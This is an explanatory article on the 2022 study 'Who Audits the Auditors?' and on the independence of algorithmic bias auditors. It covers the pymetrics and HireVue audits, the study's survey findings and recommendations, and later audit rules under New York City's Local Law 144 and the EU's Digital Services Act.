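# The 2022 study "Who Audits the Auditors?" and the independence of AI auditors

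## AI auditing before the survey, and who paid for it

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) is a study of the people and organisations that check automated systems for bias and other faults. Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini presented it in June 2022 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations, received survey answers from 152 people, interviewed leading auditors and made six policy recommendations. A 2023 version on the preprint server arXiv lists two more authors, Emma Harvey and Martha Czernuszenko. The study originated at the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy organisation for accountable AI. Buolamwini founded the League and Costanza-Chock worked there as a researcher, while Raji was at the University of California, Berkeley. The MacArthur Foundation lists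 the League as a grantee in *Improving Audits for More Accountable Algorithms*.

An AI audit, or algorithmic audit, is an evaluation of an automated system against stated criteria. The auditor reports the findings to the company or agency responsible for the system (the auditee), to the public, or to an authority such as a regulator or a court. Audits usually examine bias, but they can also cover accuracy, security, privacy or energy use. When the study began, the industry was small and had no agreed rules. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021), Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the auditing company Parity, estimated that there were 10 to 20 reputable firms. One auditor might test a company's code and data while another read its documents and interviewed its staff, and both could call their work an audit.

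### Three kinds of auditor

Costanza-Chock and colleagues classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the auditee. In a first-party audit, the auditee's own staff do the work. In a second-party audit, the auditee hires a contractor. In a third-party audit, the auditor has no contract with the auditee.

"Who Audits the Auditors?" uses Amazon's review of a hiring algorithm as its example of a first-party audit. An internal team found that the tool discriminated against women, and Amazon abandoned it. The company did not announce this, and the public learned of it from a Reuters reporter in 2018, as Alex Engler recounts in Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* (2021). The study's examples of second-party auditors include O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, which companies hire to examine their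 products.

The best-known third-party audit is the 2016 analysis of COMPAS by ProPublica, an investigative news organisation. The company Northpointe sold COMPAS, a score that estimated how likely a defendant was to reoffend. ProPublica showed that the score wrongly flagged Black defendants as future offenders more often than white defendants. Northpointe had not hired the journalists and had no say over what they published.

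Buolamwini and Raji had done work of this third kind themselves. In the 2018 *Gender Shades* audit, Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru measured how accurately commercial products identified the gender of a face, and compared the results across combinations of traits instead of one trait at a time. Raji and Buolamwini followed it in 2019 with a study of the effects of such public audits. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had for years tested facial recognition products without measuring differences between demographic groups, and so had missed that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men. *Gender Shades* helped to change that. Buolamwini and Raji's experience with this kind of audit may be relevant when weighing the study's recommendation that audit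 results be published.

Costanza-Chock said in Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased. Could auditors lend a hand?* (2022) that internal auditors see everything but their employers do not publish what they find, that contractors almost always sign nondisclosure agreements, and that outside auditors publish freely but have the least access.

Researchers do not all use these labels the same way, however. Raji and colleagues, in a 2022 paper that shares one author with "Who Audits the Auditors?", use "third-party" for an ostensibly independent body that someone engages specifically to carry out an audit. Their example is a non-profit organisation that Facebook engaged in 2018 to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. By that definition, a paid outside firm can count as a third party, while the work of journalists is not, strictly speaking, an audit. The difference matters because companies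 like to advertise their audits as "third-party", and the first public dispute over an auditor's independence in this field was partly about that label.

### The pymetrics audit

The company pymetrics sold employers a screening test of twelve short computer games. An employer's best performers in a role, usually 50 to 100 people, played the games. A model learned how their play differed from other players', then scored job applicants by how closely they resembled the high performers.

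The company promised that every model it deployed would satisfy the four-fifths rule, a test for discrimination from US federal guidelines on hiring. Under the rule, the pass rate of the group that passes least often should be at least 0.8 times that of the group that passes most often. If 60% of men and 45% of women pass, the ratio is 0.75 and the model fails.

In March 2020 pymetrics signed a contract with Northeastern University for an audit of this promise, and a team under the computer scientist Christo Wilson did the work that summer. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues report in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021) that the team worked from a blank copy of the company's model-building code, six samples from recent client projects and another project with its data. The team found that the code applied the rule correctly and that the models did not take race or gender as inputs. The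 auditors also fed the system manipulated data on "high performers" to see whether a biased model could pass the checks, and none did. They noticed, however, that nothing in the software stopped a data scientist at pymetrics from skipping the test and releasing a model anyway. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer, which the team thought a reasonable safeguard.

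The team agreed not to question the four-fifths rule as the measure of fairness or to test combined groups, such as Asian women. It also agreed not to examine whether the games measured anything relevant to a job, which the auditors considered beyond their competence as computer scientists. The audit therefore supports only the narrow claim that pymetrics did what it said it did about one legal benchmark, and it gives no reason to think that the product picked good employees.

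The auditors conceded that accepting payment would raise legitimate doubts about their objectivity. But they argued that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, only people with other means of support could do them, and graduate students would end up working for nothing. As a compromise, pymetrics paid the university in full, through a grant, before the auditors delivered any findings. The auditors did not tell the company which tests they planned, and they kept the right to publish unfavourable results, provided that pymetrics first had 30 days to fix the problem. Wilson posted the contract and the budget on Northeastern University's *Algorithm Audits* page. He had also signed a promise not to take a job with any competitor of pymetrics, which protected the company's secrets but did not make him more independent.

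FAccT accepted the paper on the audit in 2021. Four of its eight authors were pymetrics employees, including the chief executive, Frida Polli, who was listed last. The company then used the audit in its marketing. In December 2021, nineteen researchers signed a letter to the conference's executive committee that objected, among other things, to audits that the audited firms had paid for and co-written. Costanza-Chock and colleagues describe it as an open letter objecting to the "third-party" label. Three of the signatories, Young, Katell and Krafft, cite it as a private communication and make their own case in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (2022).

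Young and colleagues based their argument on medicine, where reviews of clinical research have found that company-funded studies favour the sponsor even when the methods are rigorous, because sponsors influence which questions researchers ask and which results they publish. They did not accuse the auditors of miscalculating, but they doubted that anyone would have submitted the pymetrics paper if the results had been unfavourable to pymetrics. They pointed out that Wilson sat on the conference's executive committee when it accepted the paper, and that the reviewers, who did not see authors' names, may not have known about the funding. They also disclosed their own social relationship with the founder of Parity, a competitor of pymetrics.

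The auditors can answer some of these criticisms. Wilson and colleagues state that pymetrics staff contributed to the background, design and discussion in the paper but did not write or alter the audit's methods or results, and the Northeastern team alone wrote the report that preceded it. Because the team could publish unfavorable results, the company could not simply have suppressed them. The limits on scope are harder to defend, because the right to publish does not help with questions the auditor has agreed not to examine. Under the study's definitions, an audit done under contract is a second-party audit, however carefully the parties drafted the contract. The auditors preferred their own term, "cooperative audit".

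### The HireVue audit

HireVue, another seller of hiring software, brought in ORCAA in the spring of 2020. The product under review used recorded video interviews and games to score candidates on eight traits, such as adaptability and willingness to learn. In the use that ORCAA examined, the lowest-ranked candidates were rejected without an in-person interview.

ORCAA relied mainly on interviews. It asked HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the product might fail them. It then arranged their concerns in a grid and agreed on a list of remedies with HireVue. Engler objects that ORCAA did not independently analyse HireVue's data or directly test its models, so its conclusion that the product met the legal standard relied on the company's documents.

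HireVue passed about 5% of video answers to human reviewers because they were too thin for its software to score. The audit prompted an analysis, which found that this share differed between ethnic groups. Very short answers, such as "I don't know", were a main cause. HireVue began to score these by algorithm and reported that the gap had closed. But ORCAA admitted in its *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) that it had accepted HireVue's assurances about the remedies without checking them. It ended the document by saying that HireVue deserved credit for volunteering.

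HireVue chose the use case. ORCAA had encouraged it to pick a challenging one, reasoning that hard cases teach more, and warned in the report that the choice was "not necessarily common or representative" of the company's business. In its January 2021 press release, HireVue called the same assessment "a representative use case" and quoted ORCAA's finding that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Engler accused the company of misrepresenting the audit, and the two texts support him on this point. SHRM repeated the word "representative" in its trade report *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, but also told readers that the audit was not comprehensive.

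Few people could make the comparison at the time, because HireVue required readers to sign a legal agreement before seeing the eight-page report, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. The company also announced the audit together with its decision to drop facial analysis, which critics had long attacked. HireVue had begun to phase the feature out before ORCAA's audit, but a reader of the announcement might well have credited the auditor with the decision.

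In *Industry leadership*, a post on HireVue's blog, Zuloaga (2021) instead presented the audit as part of a commitment to transparency and promised more audits. O'Neil later told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that she could not demand disclosure because clients would not hire her if she did.

Engler argues mainly that an auditor who depends on fees from auditees has to keep selling audits, and that this need will matter more than reputation or professional standards in determining which firms survive. He observes that the more thorough of the two audits came from academics with other income, and the weaker one from a firm that depended on audit contracts. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, and these two also differed in method and expertise. Engler attributes part of the gap in quality to the lack of any standard for what an audit must contain.

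### The law in early 2022

No law obliged either company to commission an audit. In 2021 New York City had passed a law requiring annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, the first such mandate in the United States, but it was not due to take effect until 2023. A federal bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which its sponsors introduced in 2019 and revived in 2022, would have required companies to assess the effects of their automated systems. The European Union was still debating the AI Act, which would set rules for high-risk systems, and the Digital Services Act, which would require independent audits of very large online platforms.

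Raji and colleagues thought that most such proposals focused on the wrong thing. Legislators specified what an audit should contain, assuming the company or its contractors would perform it, and gave far less attention to who selected and paid the auditor. Polli welcomed the New York law; in Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, she called it potentially "a big moment for the responsible regulation of this field". ORCAA went on to sell bias audits under the law to vendors of hiring tools and employers that use them.

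## The 2021 survey: who answered and what auditors reported

The pymetrics and HireVue audits became known because both companies chose to announce them. Costanza-Chock and colleagues wanted to describe the whole field, including unannounced audits. Their list of 438 people at 189 organisations included company staff, consultants, journalists, campaigners, academics and regulators, not all of whom did audits.

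They picked ten leaders in the field from this list for interviews of 45 to 60 minutes. Polli took part with Alex Vaughan, the chief science officer of pymetrics, and O'Neil was also interviewed. Three other interviewees worked for firms that sold audits or advice on AI ethics: Liz O'Sullivan of Parity, Reid Blackman of Virtue and Michelle Lee of Deloitte UK. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, also spoke on the record. Three heads of internal audit at technology and social media companies and one journalist stayed anonymous.

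The researchers used the interviews to write an anonymous online survey, which ran from 23 September to 29 October 2021. They first sent it to the people on the list, and 57 of them (13%) answered. Later they posted the link on social media and in the Algorithmic Justice League's newsletter, which brought in another 95 respondents.

Only 56 of the 152 respondents had ever worked on an audit. Twelve of these called themselves first-party auditors, 16 second-party and 11 third-party. They could choose more than one role, so at least 17 of the 56 chose none of the three. Raji is an author of both the 2022 study and *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024), but the later paper describes all 152 respondents as audit practitioners.

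Neither route produced a random sample. The League campaigns on the harms of AI, and its newsletter's readers probably worry about them more than the average auditor does. The paper does not report how many of the 56 auditors came through the newsletter or social media. Auditors with a grievance may also have been more likely to answer. The team worked in English from the United States, where 34 of the auditors were based. It heard from one auditor each in Africa, Asia and South America.

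### What auditors checked

Only three of the 43 or 46 auditors who answered the question (7%) said they used a standardised framework and set of tools. The others used their own methods, and 38% used no ready-made software such as IBM's AI Fairness 360, which measures bias. Blackman explained that such packages calculate several numerical definitions of fairness that cannot all hold at once, so someone still has to decide which definition suits the case.

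Of the 46 auditors who said which parts of a system they examined, 78% tested its accuracy and fairness on training or sample data, and the same share checked the quality of the training data. Only 52% looked at whether people could report harm or appeal a decision. (The paper's text gives 77% and 51% for the same answers.) Among specific methods, more than 70% of auditors measured a system's accuracy for separate subgroups, while 24% assessed whether the company protected whistleblowers.

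Some of the auditors' claims about their own thoroughness are doubtful. About three quarters said they tested fairness for groups beyond those the law protects. But when the researchers asked which protected groups their audits covered, more than half the auditors selected only three categories: age, race or ethnicity, and sex. Sixty-five percent said they tested combinations of traits, as *Gender Shades* had done, but the researchers could not check this because so few auditors shared examples. Polli told the researchers that correcting a model for combined groups might breach US law against treating people differently because of a protected trait.

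Of 46 auditors, 35% either did not know about systems for reporting harm or left them out of their audits. Nineteen of the 46 said that involving the people most at risk was critical to their work, but only two linked to a method that showed this involvement. These unflattering answers are probably more reliable than the favorable ones, since auditors had no obvious reason to understate their own diligence.

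### What auditors published

The researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process. Seven linked to documentation of some kind, and four linked to audit results. Several of the others said confidentiality agreements with clients stopped them.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* concludes from this that most auditors do not publish their methods or results. A request for links is a poor test of that conclusion, though it may well be true. The survey was anonymous, and an auditor who linked to a published audit would usually have revealed who they were. Others may have skipped the question because it was a nuisance. The answers to more direct questions were more encouraging. Half of the third-party auditors said they always disclosed their results, and only 16 of 43 auditors of all kinds named the ability to publish as an unmet need, although some of the other 27 may not have wanted to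 publish.

The paper contrasts this silence with the auditors' principles, and reports that 82% of auditors favoured disclosure. In its chart, however, the 82% refers to all 152 respondents, most of whom had never audited anything. The question was also about a legal duty to disclose, which 39% of respondents wanted to cover only key metrics. Even if all 96 non-auditors were in favour, about half of the 56 auditors must have been too. The paper does not give a separate figure for auditors, so the gap between what they believed and what they did could be considerably smaller than it appears.

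Respondents also named the auditors they considered "best in class". Nine named O'Neil, six named Buolamwini, Gebru and Raji, three named Wilson and two named Chowdhury. Everyone named more than once had published at least one audit. The researchers took this as a sign that publishing does not damage trust in an auditor, but respondents could hardly have named people whose work was secret. Two of the auditors on this list co-wrote the study, and the organisation that Buolamwini founded had helped to recruit the respondents. The published audit that the paper cites for O'Neil is the HireVue report, which people could read only after signing a legal agreement.

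### Access and power

No first-party auditor reported lacking access to the data or technical details they needed, but 58% of second-party auditors and 50% of third-party auditors did. The paper does not give the counts behind these percentages. Sixteen respondents were second-party auditors, and 7 out of 12 is the only fraction with a denominator of 16 or less that rounds to 58%. If that is the right count, four of the 16 did not answer the question.

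The researchers also asked 43 auditors about a longer list of needs.

| What the auditor lacked | Auditors (of 43) |
|---|---|
| A commitment from the auditee to fix problems within a set time | 28 (65%) |
| Power to require changes before the system went into use | 23 (53%) |
| Power to require changes to engineering practices | 22 (51%) |
| Reports of harm after the system went into use | 18 (42%) |
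| The system's outputs or decisions | 17 (40%) |
| Ability to publish a report | 16 (37%) |
| Ability to write an internal report | 16 (37%) |
| Contact with people whom the system affected | 15 (35%) |
| Technical inputs to the system | 15 (35%) |
| Contact with the people who built or ran the system | 10 (23%) |

Auditors lacked power more often than they lacked information. "Who Audits the Auditors?" later overstates this slightly by reporting that 65% had neither a commitment from the auditee nor the power to require changes, when the 65% figure covers only the lack of a commitment.

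With numbers this small, chance alone could move the results a good deal. A 95% interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed count. One standard formula for small samples is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share, n is the number of people and z is 1.96. For the 28 auditors out of 43, p is 0.651. The formula gives a midpoint of 0.639 and a margin of 0.137 on either side, or roughly 50% to 78%. So a majority of auditors probably did work without a commitment from the auditee, but it could have been a bare majority. For 7 out of 12 the interval runs from about 32% to 81%, which is compatible with access problems for a third of contractors or for four fifths of them. Both calculations assume random sampling. The survey did not have it, so the real uncertainty is greater.

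The difference between contractors (58%) and third parties (50%) is therefore not meaningful, since one person's answer could shift either figure by eight points or more. The difference between internal auditors and contractors is more reliable. If 12 people answered in each group and the two groups really had equal access, a split as uneven as zero against seven would occur in about one in 200 samples.

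Internal auditors had good access but still faced pressure. One head of internal audit at a social media company said that the risk and compliance department was the safest place for such a team, but also the worst, because the people who built the models hated dealing with that department. The anonymous journalist, who collected data by scraping websites, feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law. A federal court had ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that research into algorithmic discrimination did not violate the Act, but other courts disagreed about the Act's scope.

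It is also unclear how much access an audit for bias requires. The researchers asked respondents whether they agreed that such audits should look at unequal outcomes and need not consider the code. Of all respondents, 74% disagreed, but only 33% of first-party auditors and 38% of third-party auditors did. These two groups are again tiny, but many of the auditors in them seem to have thought they could find bias without seeing the code.

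80% of auditors had recommended changes that the auditee did not make. A single ignored recommendation in an auditor's career is enough to be counted here, and any experienced adviser could probably report one. A better measure would be the share of recommendations that companies rejected and how serious those were, but the study has no data on either.

### Clients and costs

The auditors ranked companies' unwillingness to be audited and the cost of an audit as the two biggest barriers. Half of the interviewees also mentioned cost. O'Sullivan, Whittaker and one of the internal auditors described companies that preferred not to investigate their own systems. The companies' lawyers reasoned that a company could more easily deny knowing about discrimination if it had never measured it. Among survey respondents, 89% agreed that companies act on ethical problems only under public pressure, but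 the sample was drawn partly from a campaign group's followers, who might be expected to think so.

The paper contains little else about money. It gives no figures on auditors' income, fees or funders, or on the share of an auditor's business that came from a single client.

The most direct evidence of clients' influence is O'Neil's remark that companies would not hire her if she insisted on disclosure. It comes from one person, but she had no reason to invent it, since it reflects poorly on her own business. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes the same problem more generally: a firm that adopts stricter independence rules than the law requires risks losing business, because clients can go to another auditor.

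However, O'Neil was talking about publication, and an auditor who cannot publish may still write a harsh private report. The survey measured only constraints on auditors, such as limits on publishing, and not whether paid auditors were more lenient. Testing for leniency would require comparing paid and unpaid audits of the same systems, or checking the verdicts of paid audits against what the systems later did.

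### Later studies of auditors

No one appears to have repeated the survey. The closest study is *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), for which Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez approached 100 people between April and August 2022 and interviewed 34, at 23 organisations in seven countries. None of the three worked on the 2022 paper, so their study is a fairly independent check. But all their interviewees came from the private sector, and they did not publish percentages comparable to the survey's.

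The two studies had consistent findings on publication. Nearly every audit that Schiff and colleagues heard about ended in a technical report, and almost all of these reports were for the client's use. Publication was mostly hypothetical, and the auditor did not decide whether to publish.

The interviews also confirm that auditors struggled to get data, but suggest that poor record-keeping was an additional cause. Many companies could not find the data themselves, or no longer knew who had made which decision about a model. The survey did not distinguish these companies from those that refused access, which matters for policy because a legal right of access would help only against refusal.

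Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations, including journalists, campaigners and government staff. Access to data was among the problems they raised most often. The researchers recruited first from their own professional networks, and their study shared an author with the survey, so some people may well have taken part in both. One auditor from a civil society group complained that companies mostly let in people "who are willing to say nice things" about the technology. If that is common, companies influence the results before an audit begins by choosing the auditor. A journalist called access a potential trap, because a company decides what the auditors it lets in can see, while anyone can study a system's outputs from outside.

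Even that outside work has become harder in some places. An interviewee pointed out that Reddit and Twitter had started charging for the data feeds that researchers relied on, after AI developers had scraped both sites for training data. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* also recounts how in 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data that users had donated. Five years after the survey, *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) still describes unequal access, with internal teams that may see a whole model and outside researchers who can often only send it queries and study the answers.

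People in both studies described auditing without a settled method. One head of internal audit told Costanza-Chock's team that there were "literally no standards". Less than a year later, the people whom Schiff and colleagues interviewed mentioned dozens of regulations, standards and frameworks, most often the EU's AI Act, which was then still a draft. But they also said that they had no agreed tests even for common problems such as bias, and that they often could not tell clients what the rules required.

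*Auditing Work* (2024) concludes from interviews with 16 experts and practitioners that New York City's hiring law, which mandated audits, failed to create an effective auditing regime. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews proposals and methods for auditing whole AI systems and reports that over half of the documents did not specify a role for the auditor. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites three works, including the 2022 study, for the claim that auditors lack shared standards, tools and protections. Raji is an author of all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem.

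*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored how much 20 evaluation reports on leading AI models, published between 2023 and 2025, disclosed about the evaluations and the people who ran them, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what the evaluators had tested, but 0.35 for the access and resources they had, and 0.15 for how the company had chosen and paid them. Only three reports scored above zero for choice and payment, and all three came from the models' developers. The seven reports by outside evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Safety Institute, scored zero for this. Because the scores cover only what a report discloses, they don't show that those evaluators had conflicts of interest, but a reader could not have ruled such conflicts out from the reports.

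The 2022 interviews bore more directly on independence than the survey did. Several of the auditors Schiff and colleagues interviewed had also built models for their clients, to improve performance or reduce bias. External auditors hoped that an audit would lead to further work, often a mixture of auditing and consulting, and many admitted that their work might not be "true" auditing. An auditor in that position has a motive to be lenient with the client, and sometimes has to judge their own work. It is still unknown whether such auditors are in fact more lenient. In November 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* listed questions that still need research, including when, why and how evaluators can be swayed.

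## The six recommendations and the audit laws that followed

In 2021, companies decided whether to hire an auditor, what the audit would cover and who would read it. Costanza-Chock and colleagues wanted legislators to take those choices away from companies, and they ended their study with six recommendations. They had gauged support by asking respondents direct questions and having them rank 13 possible policies. The figures below cover all 152 respondents unless otherwise noted in the table.

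| Recommendation | Support in the survey |
|---|---|
| Require owners and operators of AI systems to undergo independent audits against clear standards | 95% wanted a mandate (53% for high-stakes systems only, 42% for all systems); ranked first of 13 |
| Tell people when an algorithm makes decisions about them | Ranked second of 13 |
| Require disclosure of key audit results | 82% in favour (42% wanted everything released, 39% key metrics only) |
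| Take account of real-world harm, with standard ways to report it | Ranked third of 13 |
| Involve the people whom a system is most likely to harm | 41% of auditors called this critical to their own work; no figure for a legal duty |
| Evaluate auditors formally and perhaps accredit them | 75 respondents ranked accreditation last of 13 |

*Who Audits the Auditors?* presents both the 95% and the 82% as the views of auditors. This makes little difference for the mandate, since at most eight respondents did not favour one, and so at least 48 of the 56 auditors did. Auditors who sold audits also stood to gain customers from a mandate.

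Respondents split almost evenly over whether the law should define an audit (47%) or only set standards and guidelines (53%). O'Sullivan worried that a vague duty to audit would attract disingenuous firms, while O'Neil worried that legislators would define audits too narrowly.

The researchers also left open how much of an audit to publish. Restaurant hygiene inspections are public, while the International Air Transport Association keeps airline safety audits in a database that vetted parties can consult on request. Full publication could help competitors or attackers. One head of internal audit had seen workshops with the public produce sticky notes and a few small product changes, but never a change to a model.

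Accreditation was the hardest recommendation to justify from the survey, and the researchers weakened it to a proposal that accreditation be considered. They kept it because many auditors doubted their peers' rigour or expected companies to audit themselves carelessly if they could. O'Neil feared that some people in the field were technically competent but naive, and that a company could satisfy them with an audit too narrow to find much.

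Accreditors could approve auditors without proper scrutiny, and requiring a licence for all auditing could shut out journalists, civil society groups and independent researchers. ProPublica's reporters, for example, would probably not have held a licence when they examined COMPAS. A law could instead require accreditation only for the audits it mandates and leave everyone else free to study a system from outside. The paper does not discuss that option or specify whether a professional body, a public agency or an international standards organisation should accredit auditors.

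The paper calls for "independent" audits but gives no rule on who should select or pay the auditor. In arguing for disclosure, it assumes that contractors will do some of the mandated work, since clients could no longer demand complete confidentiality from them if the law required publication. That would solve O'Neil's problem with disclosure, but her clients could still replace her with a more lenient auditor.

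### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City began to enforce its 2021 law on hiring tools, Local Law 144, in July 2023 after two delays. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year and post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

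The city therefore adopted versions of three recommendations: an audit mandate, notice and disclosure. However, the law places duties only on employers. "Who Audits the Auditors?" recommended audits of owners as well as operators, and 86% of its respondents held vendors and their clients jointly responsible for biased tools. Most employers lease their tools from vendors, many of which are outside the city's jurisdiction.

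The audit consists of calculating an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, as in the four-fifths rule.

If a tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median of all candidates. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and 110 men and 90 women score above the median. The rates are 55% and 45%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.82, just above the rule's threshold of 0.8. If the employer interviews only the 40 highest scorers, 28 men and 12 women, the rates become 14% and 6%, and the ratio falls to 0.43. The law requires only the 0.82 figure. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) criticise the use of the median because employers set their own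 cut-offs.

The law sets no minimum ratio either. An employer that published a ratio of 0.43 could keep using the tool, although anyone suing it under federal discrimination law could use that ratio as evidence.

### How many employers published audits

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of manual or low-paid workers. It also included employers that the researchers already knew had published audits, which if anything raised the count.

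These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of human staff. Each employer decides whether its own use meets this test, and one company may need an audit while another that uses the same product differently does not. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt, a result Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city, which may be a small success.

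Groves and colleagues held their interviews for *Auditing Work* between July and December 2023. Some interviewees who knew how the city had drafted the law blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers for the narrow definition. Several auditors also described clients who had paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then decided not to post the audit. That choice can be rational, because a year of maximum fines for one violation comes to $547,500 and a discrimination suit could cost far more.

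The published results are consistent with this kind of selection. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet people in the audit industry told Groves's team that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, and did not answer when the researchers asked about it.

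### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. Of these audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

Most of this apparent contradiction with the earlier study could come from the unit of counting. A single audit can produce more than 20 ratios, covering seven racial categories, two sexes and their combinations, and one low ratio puts the whole audit among the 53%. The formula also compares every group with the most successful one, so when some groups are small, at least one will often fall below 0.8 by chance. The 53% therefore doesn't estimate how many tools discriminate, though it does show that employers published some unflattering numbers.

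Missing information is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the auditor left them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these people could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between

s ÷ (a + x) and (s + x) ÷ (a + x).

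Both limits assume that every applicant whose group is unknown belongs to the group being measured. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected all of them, and the upper limit assumes that it selected all of them. If a tool selected 45 of 100 women and 50% of men, the reported ratio is 0.9. If another 40 applicants did not state their sex, the women's selection rate could be from 32% to 61%, and the ratio from 0.64 to 1.21. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that applicants whose group was unknown had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure was 28%.

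Some audits had little connection to actual hiring. The city lets auditors use artificial test data when an employer has too little of its own, and 16% of the reports did so. In one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. The city also allows several employers to pool their data. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on HireVue's tools seem to share some underlying results, so a reader cannot tell how any one of these companies treats applicants.

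O'Neil was right to worry about a narrow definition. Nearly every audit covered only race and sex, the categories the law requires, and left out age and disability. The definition was also too loose to keep the audits consistent. In 54% of them, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. One auditor said tools had "passed" its tests even where it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

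### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies on complaints to enforce the law. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller called the first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

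The department had not consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which include better handling of complaints and, in some cases, demonstrations of the tools. Under these recommendations, employers can still decide whether the law applies to them. Only new legislation or new city rules could change that.

### Independence under the New York law

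Weak enforcement and employers' discretion over scope would have undermined the law even if every auditor had been fully independent. There is much less evidence on independence. The law describes an independent auditor as someone with no financial stake in the employer or the audit's outcome, but it lets the employer choose and pay the auditor. These are second-party audits by the 2022 study's definitions.

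The best evidence comes from the interviews by Groves and colleagues. Many of the auditors already had a relationship with the companies they audited. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit and called it independent, though that is a first-party audit. Several auditors also sold advice on data or on responsible use of AI, and two people who helped companies prepare for audits said this kind of work paid better than auditing. Two interviewees thought the fee itself might compromise an auditor. Others argued for closer ties, because a client with better records gives the auditor more to work with.

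One auditor said the sampling guidance was so loose that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that "would give stellar results". The auditor denied doing this, and the interviews contain no proven case of it. If clients suppressed audits because the results were poor, some paid auditors must have been willing to report them. Gerchick and colleagues excluded auditor independence from their study, and neither team compared the findings of auditors who also sold consulting with those of auditors who did not.

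Getting data was a separate difficulty. Employers often had to persuade vendors to release it, and nondisclosure agreements sometimes prevented this. One client had no records of applicants' sex and assumed an even split, because the national population is about half male and half female. Even an auditor with no ties to that client would have lacked those records.

### Platform audits in the European Union

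The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to be audited at least once a year. The audit covers their compliance with the whole Act, including its rules on illegal content, advertising and risks to society. The audited company appoints and pays the auditor.

The Act has stricter independence rules than New York's law. According to Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, an auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and consulting, training or software services related to the audited matters count as a conflict of interest. But the European Commission added a sentence to the final version of its detailed rules that allows a firm to audit a platform whose accounts it also audits. Terzis and colleagues read this as an invitation to Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, the four largest accounting firms.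 They doubt that a firm with a valuable financial audit to protect would readily publish a negative report on the same client's algorithms.

They also object that the platform drafts the benchmarks for its own audit. An auditor who thinks a benchmark could be better can still give a "positive with comments" opinion. New York prescribed one calculation, while the EU left most of the method to the auditor and the platform, which makes audits inconsistent. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how the audits of eight platforms handled the duty to let users label influencer advertising. Every platform passed, although the auditors interpreted the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour.

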